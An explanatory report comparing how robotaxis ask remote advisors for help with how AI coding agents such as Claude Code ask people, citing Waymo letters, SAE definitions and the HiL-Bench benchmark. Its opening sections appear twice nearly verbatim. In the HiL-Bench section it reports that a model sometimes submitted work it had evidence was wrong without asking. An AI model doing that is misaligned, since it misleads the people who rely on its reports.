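# Robotaxi help requests and AI agent help requests: how the question changes the human answer

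## How self-driving cars and software agents ask people for help

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives with no human driver on board. A software agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer, such as fixing a program or changing a customer's account. Both do most of their work without human help, but when their software cannot decide what to do next, they can send a question to a person.

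*Fleet response* (2024), from the robotaxi company Waymo, describes how a car that reaches a construction site with cones in an unusual pattern may ask a remote worker to confirm which lane is closed. The worker looks through the car's cameras and answers. Suppose, by comparison, that a coding agent is adding refunds to an online shop. Its instructions allow refunds for 30 days, but a policy file in the codebase allows only 14, so the agent asks which rule to implement. It can't settle this by studying the code further, so somebody at the shop has to know, or decide, what the business wants.

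### Advising a car and driving it

The hardware and software that drive a robotaxi make up its automated driving system, or ADS. The term comes from industry standard J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). An ADS can perform the whole "dynamic driving task" for a sustained period. The task covers steering, controlling speed, recognizing and responding to objects, planning maneuvers and signaling, but not choosing the destination.

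J3016 grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5 and lists a driverless ride-hailing car that serves a fixed area as an example of Level 4. At that level, the automated driving system (ADS) must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without human help. A minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The car may stop in its lane or pull out of traffic before stopping.

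A remote person can help a self-driving car in two ways. In remote assistance, the person provides information or advice that helps the car continue its trip, while the automated driving system (ADS) still performs the entire driving task. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time and has authority to overrule the ADS. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) gives the example of a car that has to pass something. The remote person is driving if they perform the pass themselves, but assisting if they send instructions that the car carries out on its own. Even drawing a new path around a construction zone counts as assistance under SAE's J3016 standard, because the ADS still has to follow the path and watch for people on it.

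Waymo says its remote staff only give advice, whereas Tesla told a US senator that its staff can also take control and drive at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

Advising a car can be hard to distinguish from driving it. In another J3016 example, a car stops for an object in its lane. A remote assistant sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. But classifying objects is part of the driving task, which the ADS has to perform in full. *Taxonomy on Remote Human Input Systems* (2021) therefore allows the assistant to classify the object but not to pass the classification to the ADS. On this reading, "proceed" is acceptable but "that is a bag" is doubtful, although SAE's definition of remote assistance includes information as well as advice. This leaves the status of Waymo's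 question about the cones unclear.

The safety researcher Phil Koopman raises a more serious objection in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*. Remote assistants may have to decide whether a shape is a person, whether a car may enter the opposing lane, or whether it can safely move after a crash. Koopman regards these as driving decisions, whatever the industry calls them, because a wrong one can hurt somebody. BSI (2023), the British standards body, excludes "immediate safety critical interventions" from remote assistance, but that definition cannot prevent a car from sending a dangerous question. SAE's distinction is still useful for describing who moves the car, but it is a poor guide to how much harm an answer can do.

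## How self-driving cars and software agents ask people for help

A robotaxi is a self-driving taxi with no human driver on board. A software agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer, such as fixing a program or changing a customer's account. Both do most of their work without human help, but sometimes their software cannot decide what to do next. They can then ask a person.

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes how a robotaxi may ask for help at a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The car contacts a remote worker to confirm which lane the cones close, and the worker looks through the car's cameras and answers. A coding agent adding refunds to an online shop might find that its instructions allow refunds for 30 days, but a policy file in the same codebase allows only 14. The agent asks which rule to implement. It can't find the answer in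 the code, because somebody at the shop has to know, or decide, what the business wants.

### Advising a car and driving it

The hardware and software that drive a robotaxi make up its automated driving system, or ADS. The term comes from industry standard J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). An ADS can perform the whole "dynamic driving task" for a sustained period. The task covers steering, controlling speed, recognizing and responding to objects, planning maneuvers and signaling, but not choosing the destination.

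J3016 grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and one of its examples of Level 4 is a driverless ride-hailing car that serves a fixed area. A Level 4 automated driving system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without human help. A minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The car may stop in its lane or pull out of traffic first.

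A person can help a self-driving car from a distance by assisting it or by driving it. In remote assistance, the person gives information or advice that helps the car continue its trip while the automated driving system (ADS) still performs the entire driving task. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time and has authority to overrule the ADS. The same maneuver can involve either kind of help. In an example from SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), a person who performs a passing maneuver remotely is driving, while a person who sends instructions for the car to carry out by itself is assisting. Even drawing a new path around a construction zone counts as assistance under J3016, since the ADS still has to follow the path and watch for people on it.

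Waymo says its remote staff only give advice, while Tesla told a US senator that its remote staff can also drive the car at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

Advising a car can be hard to distinguish from driving it. Another example in J3016 concerns a car that stops for an object in its lane. A remote assistant sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. But classifying objects is part of the driving task, which the ADS has to perform in full. *Taxonomy on Remote Human Input Systems* (2021) therefore allows the assistant to classify the object but not to pass that classification to the ADS. On this reading, the assistant may tell the car to proceed, but it is doubtful whether the assistant may tell it that the object is a bag, although SAE's definition of remote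 assistance includes information as well as advice. The same uncertainty applies to Waymo's question about the cones.

The safety researcher Phil Koopman raises a more serious objection in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*. Remote assistants may have to decide whether a shape is a person, whether a car may enter the opposing lane, or whether it can safely move after a crash. Koopman considers these driving decisions, whatever the industry calls them, because a wrong one can hurt somebody. BSI (2023), the British standards body, excludes immediate safety-critical interventions from its definition of remote assistance, but assistants can still receive dangerous questions. SAE's distinction correctly describes who moves the car, but it is a poor guide to how much harm an answer can do.

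Regulators have not settled the vocabulary either. GlobalAutoRegs's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records that a United Nations working group failed to agree on definitions of "remote intervention" and "remote interaction", and that a later proposal treats the two terms as synonyms.

### Help requests, supervision and interruption

The AI company Anthropic acknowledges in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that there is no agreed definition of an agent. It defines one as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or messaging other agents.

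Anthropic examined 500,000 completed turns of its coding agent, Claude Code, to see why the agent stopped. Claude Code stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 percent), followed by gathering diagnostic information or test results (21 percent), asking about vague or incomplete instructions (13 percent), requesting missing passwords or other access (12 percent), and requesting approval (11 percent). Claude classified the stops itself, so the shares are approximate, and they describe a single product for programmers. An agent may ask for approval because it is unsure, but Claude Code's default settings also require the user to approve every action.

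A help request is a question or a request for approval that a car or an agent sends to a person. Under continuous supervision, by contrast, a person watches the whole time and decides when to step in, as a driver does with adaptive cruise control. SAE International illustrates the difference with a ringing telephone, which a person can notice without having been watching it. Waymo states in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its staff respond to specific requests from the automated driving system and do not continuously monitor any vehicle.

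*On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026) applies the same rule to robots that use a language model to plan their actions. The operator was told to step in only if a robot asked. In a comparison version without human help, work stalled when the robots failed to detect or grasp an object.

A Level 3 car can also alert a person, but the person is then expected to take over the driving or bring the car to a safe stop, not to give an answer that the car can use.

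People can also interrupt an agent without being asked. About a third of the interruptions in Anthropic's data supplied missing technical context or corrections, so some of those users were in effect answering a question the agent had not asked. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for users with 750 sessions of experience. Interruptions also rise with experience, from 5 percent of turns to around 9 percent. Experienced users seem to answer fewer approval requests and monitor the agent more themselves.

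### From the problem to the resumed task

Requests from cars and agents go through the same steps. The machine detects a problem, writes a question and sends it to a person, called the responder. The responder works out what is happening and answers. The machine then checks the answer and resumes its work.

A robotaxi or software agent has to notice a problem before it can ask for help. An agent that silently picks the 14-day rule, for example, sends no request. Koopman argues in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that a robotaxi is not necessarily unsafe when it meets something it cannot handle, but it can be if it does not detect the limit of its own competence. After a collision in San Francisco, a Cruise robotaxi alerted its operations center, but it had misdiagnosed the crash and began to pull over without waiting for a reply, dragging a pedestrian trapped underneath. Claude Code asked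 for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic warns that it may still not stop at the right moments.

A self-driving car's question is easier to write because the car can send a view of its surroundings with it. Waymo's staff see live camera feeds and a three-dimensional picture of what the car perceives, and they can rewind the video. An agent can attach files, but it has to work out which ones matter and explain why. Humwork is a start-up that connects agents to human experts. The job it advertises in *Founding Engineer* includes building the tools that decide when an agent should ask and how it should describe the problem. Humwork also has to find an expert in the right field, whereas a robotaxi company keeps staff on duty for known kinds of questions.

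The responder then has to catch up. *FleetAgent* (2026), a proposed system that monitors a fleet and alerts human operators, lists what an operator must understand when switching to another vehicle: the scene, the car's planned actions, how it is interacting with others, and why it may need help. Nearly all of this concerns the present. The refund question also involves the past, because someone wrote the 14-day rule for a reason that may no longer apply.

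An answer to a car can be very short. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) gives "wait" and "bypass from left" as example commands, and *When Stopping Fails* (2026) adds that the car must be able to interpret guidance without ambiguity. An agent can process a paragraph of ordinary prose, which lets the responder explain an exception but leaves more room for misreading.

Waymo's ADS then evaluates the advice and can reject it, and every company Markey's office questioned claimed its cars would ignore dangerous guidance. The office doubts this, citing a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it wrong information. A coding agent can check the answer by running tests, but either refund rule would pass a test written to match it.

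A car also keeps sensing while it waits, so the obstruction may clear before anyone replies. Several companies told Markey's office that a car that cannot reach a responder in time will often go to a minimal risk condition, meaning it stops. A car may also stop before it asks for help. AVSC (2023), an industry safety consortium, describes cars that request assistance when they meet circumstances beyond their design and have to stop. Stopping does not always resolve the problem, and in many of the incidents in *When Stopping Fails*, first responders had to obtain remote assistance or disable the self-driving system by hand. Agents often work in turns, as in a conversation. Hu (2025), in *Agents are Robots Too*, observes that an agent may be unable to react to changes while it waits for a tool to finish, and the same would hold for one waiting for a person.

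### What places a request on the scale

A request is scene-bounded if a responder can answer it using what the vehicle's sensors show and general driving rules. It is open-ended if the answer depends on history, goals or authority that the request does not contain. Most requests fall between these extremes, and their position depends on where the needed information is, how many answers are possible, who is entitled to answer, and whether anyone can check the answer. The entries below are judgments about five typical requests, not measurements.

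| Request | Where the information lies | Possible answers | Who is entitled to answer | Can the machine check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which lane do the cones close? | Camera view and road rules | One for each lane, or none | Any trained advisor | Partly, with its sensors |
| Can the car drive over this object? | Camera view | Proceed, wait or go around | Any trained advisor | Partly, with its sensors |
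| Can the car move after this crash? | Camera view, perhaps people at the scene | Few | A specialist, perhaps with emergency services | Poorly |
| What is the password for this account? | With the account's owner | One | Whoever controls access | Yes, by logging in |
| Which refund rule applies? | In the shop's policy and intentions | Two on paper, more in practice | Someone with authority over refunds | Not from the code |

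Requests from cars and agents overlap on this scale. Only the right person can supply the password, but that person can do so in seconds, and the agent can immediately check whether it works. The crash question has few possible answers, but the cameras may not show a person under the car. Waymo lets only a separate team with its own certification handle post-collision work.

Training can help a responder see and understand more. A remote advisor, a responder paid to answer robotaxi requests, can learn to interpret odd traffic cone patterns across a city. But training can't give an outsider the right to set a shop's refund policy. That right belongs to the task owner, the person who set the agent's task or has authority over its goal.

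### Existing comparisons

No published study appears to have compared the two kinds of help request. The same start-up makes the most direct comparison in a sales pitch, its launch post on Y Combinator's *Humwork* page, where it notes that Waymo has remote assistance and promises "the equivalent for AI agents". It gives no data comparing the two. Its experts talk to the agent, not the user, which may work well for a bug that a senior engineer can diagnose, but an outside engineer would still not know which refund rule the shop wants.

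Hu, who worked at Waymo before moving to coding agents, compares the two technologies in much more detail. He covers feedback from actions, the timing of observations, simulation and learning from failures in use, but not what either system asks a person. Any comparison of response times or answer quality is therefore an inference from evidence that researchers and companies gathered separately, on different tasks and with different measures.

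## What a robotaxi asks and how a remote advisor answers

Most of the public detail about robotaxi help requests comes from letters that seven self-driving companies sent to Senator Markey in February and March 2026. His website has all seven in one file, which opens with the answers from Aurora, a self-driving truck company (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo's letter, the longest of the seven, and the company's 2024 explanation together give enough detail to follow a request from beginning to end. However, both documents describe how Waymo intends the procedure to work, and no log of real requests appears to be public.

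### From the car's question to the advisor's answer

At the construction site with the oddly placed cones, the car requests help when the scene is ambiguous to its automated driving system (ADS). Waymo explains in its letter to Markey that the ADS contacts a remote advisor when more context might help, even if it could confidently proceed alone.

Waymo's software then matches the car with an available advisor who is certified for that type of request. Each advisor's account opens only the tools they have qualified to use, and advisors have no access to the system that enforces this restriction. An advisor qualified to check cabins but not to suggest paths should never receive a question about a path.

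The advisor can compare the live camera feeds with the car's three-dimensional picture to spot the car's mistakes, such as a cone that is obvious on camera but missing from the picture. The advisor can also rewind the video to check something the car has already passed, such as a sign at the start of the roadworks. The advisor then indicates which lane the cones close, and the ADS works out how to drive past them.

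The car does not have to follow the advisor's answer. In a video that Waymo cites in its letter, an advisor suggests a route, but the car waits because a bicyclist is about to enter that path. When the road clears, the car backs up to make space. The advisor then makes a second suggestion, to merge back onto the road, and the car does so. Waymo says it checks in every software release that the ADS still rejects unsafe path suggestions.

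Once the car proceeds, the advisor returns to what Waymo calls the "work assignment pool" and waits for a request from another vehicle. Nobody has to stay with the first car or remember anything about it. If the advice does not help, the car may stop where it is. It can sometimes start moving again by itself, but Waymo acknowledges that in other cases roadside staff have to retrieve it.

### From cabin checks to proposed paths

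Waymo describes remote advisors as doing several kinds of work, of which plotting routes around obstacles is among the more difficult.

In the simplest cases, an advisor checks whether anyone is in the car or whether the cabin is clean. Some questions about the outside world are almost as simple. After a suspected crash, for example, the car sends an alert so a person can confirm whether there was a collision. The cone question requires slightly more interpretation, because the advisor has to work out what the road crew meant.

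Other answers influence the car's route more directly. An advisor can mark a lane as closed, leaving the ADS to choose among the others, or request that the car use a particular lane. Waymo says advisors propose a path for the car to consider only "in the most complex scenarios". The company does not publish the share of each request type, so outsiders cannot tell how rare proposed paths are.

A simple request can also become difficult. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who dozed off in a robotaxi going home from a party in Los Angeles. He woke to firefighters opening the door and asking if he was OK. A camera that can show whether a seat is occupied may not show whether a motionless rider is asleep or ill.

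### How often people answer

Waymo says the ADS resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before an advisor answers. This is plausible, because obstructions clear and cones may make more sense from a few meters further on. If so, a count of all requests would exaggerate how much the cars depend on people. The requests advisors answer are also likely to be harder than average, since the ADS has already resolved many of the easy ones.

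Outsiders can't check the claim. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles start a remote assistance session and what proportion of sessions change the vehicle's driving plan. All seven refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help, his office found. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and taxis, argued that companies measure this differently and that the numbers could mislead. Waymo said its rate of requests per mile had fallen materially but treated the figures as trade secrets.

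Markey's office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. Waymo replies that the raw number of requests is not material to how well the ADS performs. Waymo has a point, because its cars request help even when they can proceed. But Waymo also withheld the proportion of sessions that changed a driving plan, which would have avoided much of that problem.

Staffing puts a rough upper limit on how many questions advisors can answer. As of February 17, 2026, Waymo had about 70 advisors on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one advisor for roughly 43 cars. The fleet provided over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy advisors on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week, or at most about 106 seconds per ride. If each answer took 15 seconds, they could in principle answer seven questions on every ride. The true number may be far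 lower, but the small staff does not prove that the cars rarely need help.

No newer staffing figure appears to be public. In September 2026, Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* still gave 70 as the total number of advisors Waymo employs, but 70 is the number at work at one time. The fleet has meanwhile grown. In June, NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a recall letter from the US road safety regulator, listed 3,871 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system. By November, Waymo's driverless fleet had reached 4,488, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Dividing the new fleet size by the old staffing figure would be misleading, because Waymo may have hired more advisors since February or the cars may need less help.

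### How other companies divide the work

Motional's robotaxis do more of the advisor's work in advance. When one of them meets unusual traffic controls in a pickup area, it stops and sends the advisor a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The advisor can approve the plan or suggest another. In an example from Motional's letter, the advisor asks for two lane changes in a row so the car can go around a blocked area instead of waiting for it to clear. If nobody can solve the problem remotely, the car stays stopped and Motional may send staff to it.

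About 90 percent of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual static obstacles. After the company improved its cars' ability to change lanes and avoid objects, the share fell to about 6 percent. So the popular picture of an advisor guiding a car around things in the road was once fairly accurate, at least at Motional. These figures are shares of all interactions, so they don't show whether the total fell. Motional doesn't say what its advisors deal with now.

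May Mobility's advisors likewise suggest driving choices or approve ones that the vehicle proposes. The company says these choices may take the vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior", so the advisor's approval gives permission as well as information. The ADS can adjust or delay a suggestion, and the system blocks expired commands.

Zoox, the robotaxi company, shows its advisors the automated driving system's visual and audio input and its planned next action. The advisors may assess the scene or suggest a path. When they are too busy, Zoox can bring in more advisors, move sessions to another center, or reduce the number of robotaxis available to riders. Nuro, which supplies self-driving technology to carmakers, describes its advisors' contributions only as "limited, structured input".

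Aurora's advisors help trucks, not taxis, but the arrangement is similar. Interiano gives an unusual road closure as an example of when a truck would benefit from human judgment.

Tesla gives its remote staff the most power. Either the ADS or a rider can request help, and staff can speak to riders through the car. Staff can also change the car's path or destination, lock and unlock its doors, restart its systems, and move it a short distance forward or backward. As a last resort, they can take direct control of a car that is stationary or moving at no more than 2 mph, then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla justifies this in its letter as a way to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

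Waymo has a much more limited tool for a similar problem. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road, a specially trained advisor can prompt it to move forward at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. Waymo told Markey that it had never used the tool outside training. Waymo does not call this remote driving, but it is closer to remote driving than answering a question about cones is.

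### Why the answers can be short

Waymo's requests come in fixed types, so the company can teach and test its advisors on each one. Trainees attend lectures on how the automated driving system works, watch experienced advisors, and practice in simulations that replay real events. They must pass a certification test for each request type before handling it live, and they recertify every six months. An advisor who makes a mistake loses the certification until they complete further training.

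When a real question arrives, the advisor therefore already knows what kind of answer the car can use and which tool to open, and only has to learn what is different about this street.

The background knowledge is also widely shared. About half of Waymo's advisors work in the Philippines, where they need a local driver's license, good English and training in the road rules of the places where the cars drive. Markey's office objects that a foreign license is no substitute for passing a US driving exam, because the rules vary by location. This is a reasonable objection to Waymo's hiring standards. The two sides disagree about how advisors should learn the rules, but neither suggests that an advisor must know the passenger or even live in the same city.

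Advisors can usually ignore the purpose of the trip as well, because it does not affect whether a lane is closed. Zoox gives its advisors no access to riders' personal information. Motional's advisors cannot see or hear inside the cabin, so they could not do the occupancy checks that Waymo's advisors do. Tesla's staff may need to know more when they change a destination, but they can ask the rider.

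### When the street scene is not enough

Waymo sends its more complex and urgent cases to its Event Response Team, which consists of its most senior advisors and works only in the United States. The team responds to collisions, talks to police and riders, gathers information for regulators and arranges towing. An incident may involve several people with different needs, so team members can't just answer one question and move on to the next request.

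The response to a collision can start with the yes-or-no alert described earlier, but confirming that something hit the car does not establish what the car should do next. Waymo designed its ADS to pull over after it detects a collision, whether or not a person confirms it. Pulling over probably reduces the danger in most crashes, but it made the Cruise crash in San Francisco worse.

At emergency scenes, other people also need the car to move immediately. In March 2026, Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* described how a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. The car had been picking up a passenger nearby and stopped sideways across the road while attempting a U-turn. Bystanders shouted at it to go. A police officer scanned a QR code on its side to contact Waymo's specialists and got in about half a minute later.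 With Waymo's help, he then disengaged the automated driving system and drove the car into a parking garage.

Waymo said the episode lasted less than three minutes. The ambulance took another route, and police reported no serious consequences. It is unclear whether the car had asked for help before the officer arrived. The remote specialists helped clear the way by giving the officer access to the car and helping him take control, not by advising the car. Axios also quotes Koopman, who says people can "muddle through" a new and uncertain situation, which is where machine learning performs worst. The officer could see what was happening and had the authority to decide where the car should go.

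Robotaxis can struggle to follow police directions even when nothing else is wrong. In November 2026, Waymo issued a recall to improve how its cars respond to people directing traffic by hand at intersections. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer. AutoSpies, a less authoritative source, gives more detail from Waymo's filing. The car stopped when the officer signaled it to. Cross-traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car rolled forward into a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

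Neither account mentions a remote advisor, but one who joined after the officer disappeared and looked only at the live cameras could have made the same mistake. The order to stop still applied, but the advisor would have had to rewind the video to see it.

Other situations are hard because it is unclear what people mean by their actions. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, by the car journalist Mack Hogan, describes a rolling roadblock, in which a police car with flashing lights weaves slowly across a freeway to hold back traffic. A Waymo car that met one in California tried to drive past. Hogan had not known about the maneuver before he moved to the state, but when he first saw one, he slowed down and stayed behind the police car. An advisor in Michigan or the Philippines might never have seen one either. Now that Waymo knows about the problem, it can add rolling roadblocks to its training,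 and they can become another familiar type of request.

Training helps less when the question is whose instructions to follow. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer, or if a police detour leads onto a highway where the car is not allowed to drive. The detour is a realistic problem because Waymo suspended all its freeway driving in November 2026, after California banned its cars from the state's freeways. An advisor could see all of this on camera and still not know whether the officer's order overrides the company's restriction. Someone with authority at Waymo would have to decide, in advance or while the car waits.

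## What a software agent asks and what the responder must know

Someone working with a software agent can't know in advance which kinds of request may come, as a remote robotaxi advisor can, because the agent can ask about anything that affects its task. The best public evidence of what agents ask is Anthropic's breakdown of why Claude Code stops. Claude itself sorted the 500,000 turns behind the breakdown, each a stretch of work from start to stop. Anthropic's staff merged some similar groups but could not read the conversations for privacy reasons. The five published groups add up to 92 percent, so the list is incomplete.

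### Why Claude Code stops

Requests for diagnostic information or test results (21 percent) are the most similar to a robotaxi's questions. An agent that cannot see the website it is repairing may ask the user to load a page and copy the error message. The user only has to look, but must have access to that computer.

Requests for passwords and other access (12 percent) have short answers too, but the responder must also decide whether the agent should have that access. Approval requests (11 percent) vary much more in how much the responder must know. Almost anyone on a project can approve a test run, but approving the deletion of a database table requires knowing which other programs use it and whether a backup exists, even though the answer is only yes or no. Questions about vague instructions (13 percent) are usually open-ended, because often only the person who wrote an instruction knows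 what it meant.

Choices between approaches, the largest group (35 percent), vary widely in how much the responder must know. An agent may ask which of two libraries to use for drawing charts, and any experienced programmer could pick one. It may also ask whether to erase closed accounts or hide them. To answer that, the responder must know the relevant privacy law, what the company has promised its customers, and whether support staff ever need to restore an account, none of which appears in the two options.

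Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic's summary, which the investors' professional body CFA UK reproduces, also includes a separate comparison. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Cosmic, a software vendor, reports second-hand that Claude Code asked in 16.4 percent of turns and people interrupted in 7.1 percent. The comparison between complex and simple tasks is more useful here because it suggests that the agent asks more when there is more to be unsure about. However, Anthropic warns that some of the questions may be unnecessary, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before it changes anything, may affect how often it asks.

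### The refund question in full

The refund question from the online shop becomes harder if the shop also sells annual plans. Suppose the head of subscriptions asks a coding agent to let members cancel on the website instead of by email. The agent finds two rules for canceled annual plans in the billing system. The website's code refunds the unused months, but the support staff's program refunds nothing after the first 30 days. A member who paid $240 in January and cancels at the end of April would get $160 under the website's rule and nothing under the support rule. The agent therefore asks whether members who cancel should get a refund for the unused months.

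To answer this question properly, the responder needs information from several places and the right to decide, even though it looks about as simple as asking which lane the cones close.

| What the responder needs | Why it matters | Where it lies |
|---|---|---|
| The code path | It shows which rule applies to which members today | In the codebase, where the agent can trace it |
| The contracts | Some members may have negotiated their own refund terms | With sales or legal staff, perhaps in signed documents the agent cannot open |
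| Past decisions | The 30-day limit may have a purpose, or it may be a leftover | In old tickets and notes on code changes, or only in somebody's memory |
| The purpose of the change | The shop may want fewer emails, happier members or compliance with a new law | With the head of subscriptions |
| Authority to decide | The choice costs money and commits the shop | With whoever is in charge of refunds, perhaps the finance director |

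The agent may be able to answer the question itself by checking which refund rules the website's code uses. If no part of the website still uses the rule that refunds unused months, only the 30-day rule is in force, and the agent could keep that rule and say so in its report. If both rules are in use, the shop has been treating members differently depending on how they cancel, and someone has to decide whether that should continue.

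The contracts may show that neither option is right for every customer. Suppose 40 companies bought plans for their employees and negotiated refunds for unused months. Applying the 30-day rule to them would break their contracts, so the correct answer is to apply it only to the other customers, which the agent did not offer as an option.

Past decisions matter because an odd rule may solve a problem that is no longer visible. The support team may have introduced the 30-day limit after people bought discounted annual plans, used them for two months and canceled. An engineer who sees only the code might mistake the limit for an inconsistency and remove it, and the abuse would start again.

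Perhaps nobody has everything in the table. The head of subscriptions knows why the shop wants the button but may never have heard of the 30-day limit, and the engineer who wrote the limit may have left. An experienced support worker might know the history and the contracts but have no right to set the policy. The responder can choose an option in seconds but may need much longer to gather what the choice depends on.

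### Designed questions and self-written questions

Waymo's help requests come in fixed types, so when a car encounters the cones, its software has to detect that it needs help and select a type, but it does not have to create a new one.

Software agents also ask some questions that were designed in advance. According to *Claude Code*, the AI Agent Index's public profile of the product, the agent needs permission to run commands, edit files or read files outside the folder where it started. Because fixed kinds of action trigger these prompts, a company could in principle train people to answer them, much as Waymo does.

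No designer could have listed the question about annual plans in advance. The agent has to notice that two pieces of code, perhaps in different folders, contradict each other, and then judge whether more reading could settle the matter. If not, it has to write a question that someone who has not seen the code can answer. If it asks only what the shop's refund policy is, the responder will not know that the code contains a second rule, and may give the true but unhelpful reply that the policy is on the website.

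A car can also fail to detect that it needs help, as the Cruise crash showed. But an agent that detects a problem can still ask about the wrong part of it, or ask so broadly that the answer is useless.

### How often agents notice what is missing

Anthropic's data cover the questions Claude Code asked, but not the ones it should have asked. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) measures both by removing or obscuring information in the tasks it gives agents. The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, added 1,131 blockers, nearly four per task, to 150 programming tasks and 150 database-query tasks. A blocker is a gap, ambiguity or contradiction in the information that the agent must resolve to do the task correctly.

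About 42 percent of the blockers are missing information, such as the definition of "quick" in a task to count "quick pit stops." Another 36 percent are ambiguous requests, such as a search for countries in the Middle East, which people would list differently. The remaining 22 percent are contradictions, such as two requirements that conflict over whether administrators have a special privilege. The two rules for annual plans would belong in this group.

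Reviewers checked that each blocker was realistic and had a single exact answer that an agent could not guess or look up. Real questions often have no single exact answer. The best answer about annual plans might be that it depends on the member's contract, and somebody would still have to find out which contract each member has.

Most blockers in HiL-Bench become visible only after the agent starts work. Trinh and colleagues tested this on the database tasks by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the task description and a way to ask questions, but no access to the database or the business documents. The share of blockers it resolved fell from 61 percent to 11 percent. So an agent that asks all its questions at the start will probably miss most of what it needs to know.

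To ask for help, the agent sends a question to a simulated person. A language model compares the question with the list of blockers and returns the stored answer if the question matches one. If the question matches none or is too broad, the model replies only that it is irrelevant. Real responders are less predictable and rarely have a perfect answer prepared.

Trinh and colleagues score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1, which combines two proportions. Precision is the number of relevant questions divided by the number of all questions asked. Recall is the number of blockers the agent resolved divided by the number of all blockers in the task. The formula is:

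Ask-F1 = (2 × precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

Suppose an agent asks 50 questions about a task with five blockers and resolves four of them. Its recall is 4/5, or 80 percent, but its precision is only 4/50, or 8 percent. Its Ask-F1 is (2 × 0.08 × 0.80) / 0.88, or about 14.5 percent. An ordinary average would be 44 percent, which is too high for an agent that asked 46 questions that resolved no blockers.

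The measure weights every question equally, so a question that takes a colleague five seconds to answer counts as much as one that takes an afternoon. As the formula is written, an agent could also repeat one relevant question many times without lowering its precision.

The main results compare the percentage of tasks each model passed when it had all the information with the percentage it passed when it had to ask. A model passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

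| Model and type of task | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 55.3 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 | 44.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, programming | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 | 56.5 | 33.2 |
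| GPT-5.4, programming | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 | 41.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 | 29.9 |

These figures come from the results table in Trinh and colleagues' paper, which differs slightly from the text. The text gives the best pass rates as 38 percent for database tasks and 12 percent for programming, while the table has 39.3 and 9.4. The text also gives average Ask-F1 scores of 40.5 and 37.4 percent, but the table's rows average about 39 and 35. The discrepancies are too small to change the overall finding, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences between models.

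The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task on average, so they missed most of the blockers. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, but many were irrelevant. In 8 of the 20 database failures in which Claude Opus 4.6 pursued the wrong goal or made up information, it had evidence that its work was wrong and submitted it anyway, even though it could have asked for help. The sample is small, and another language model classified the failures, but these failures suggest that an agent that notices a problem does not always ask about it.

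### How far to trust the HiL-Bench result

Part of this large gap exists because Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if their reference models passed it no more than 5 percent of the time without asking. The near-zero scores of agents that could not ask therefore reflect the selection and do not show that most real tasks are impossible without help. The selection does not explain why agents that could ask did so badly, since the right questions would have given them all the information they needed.

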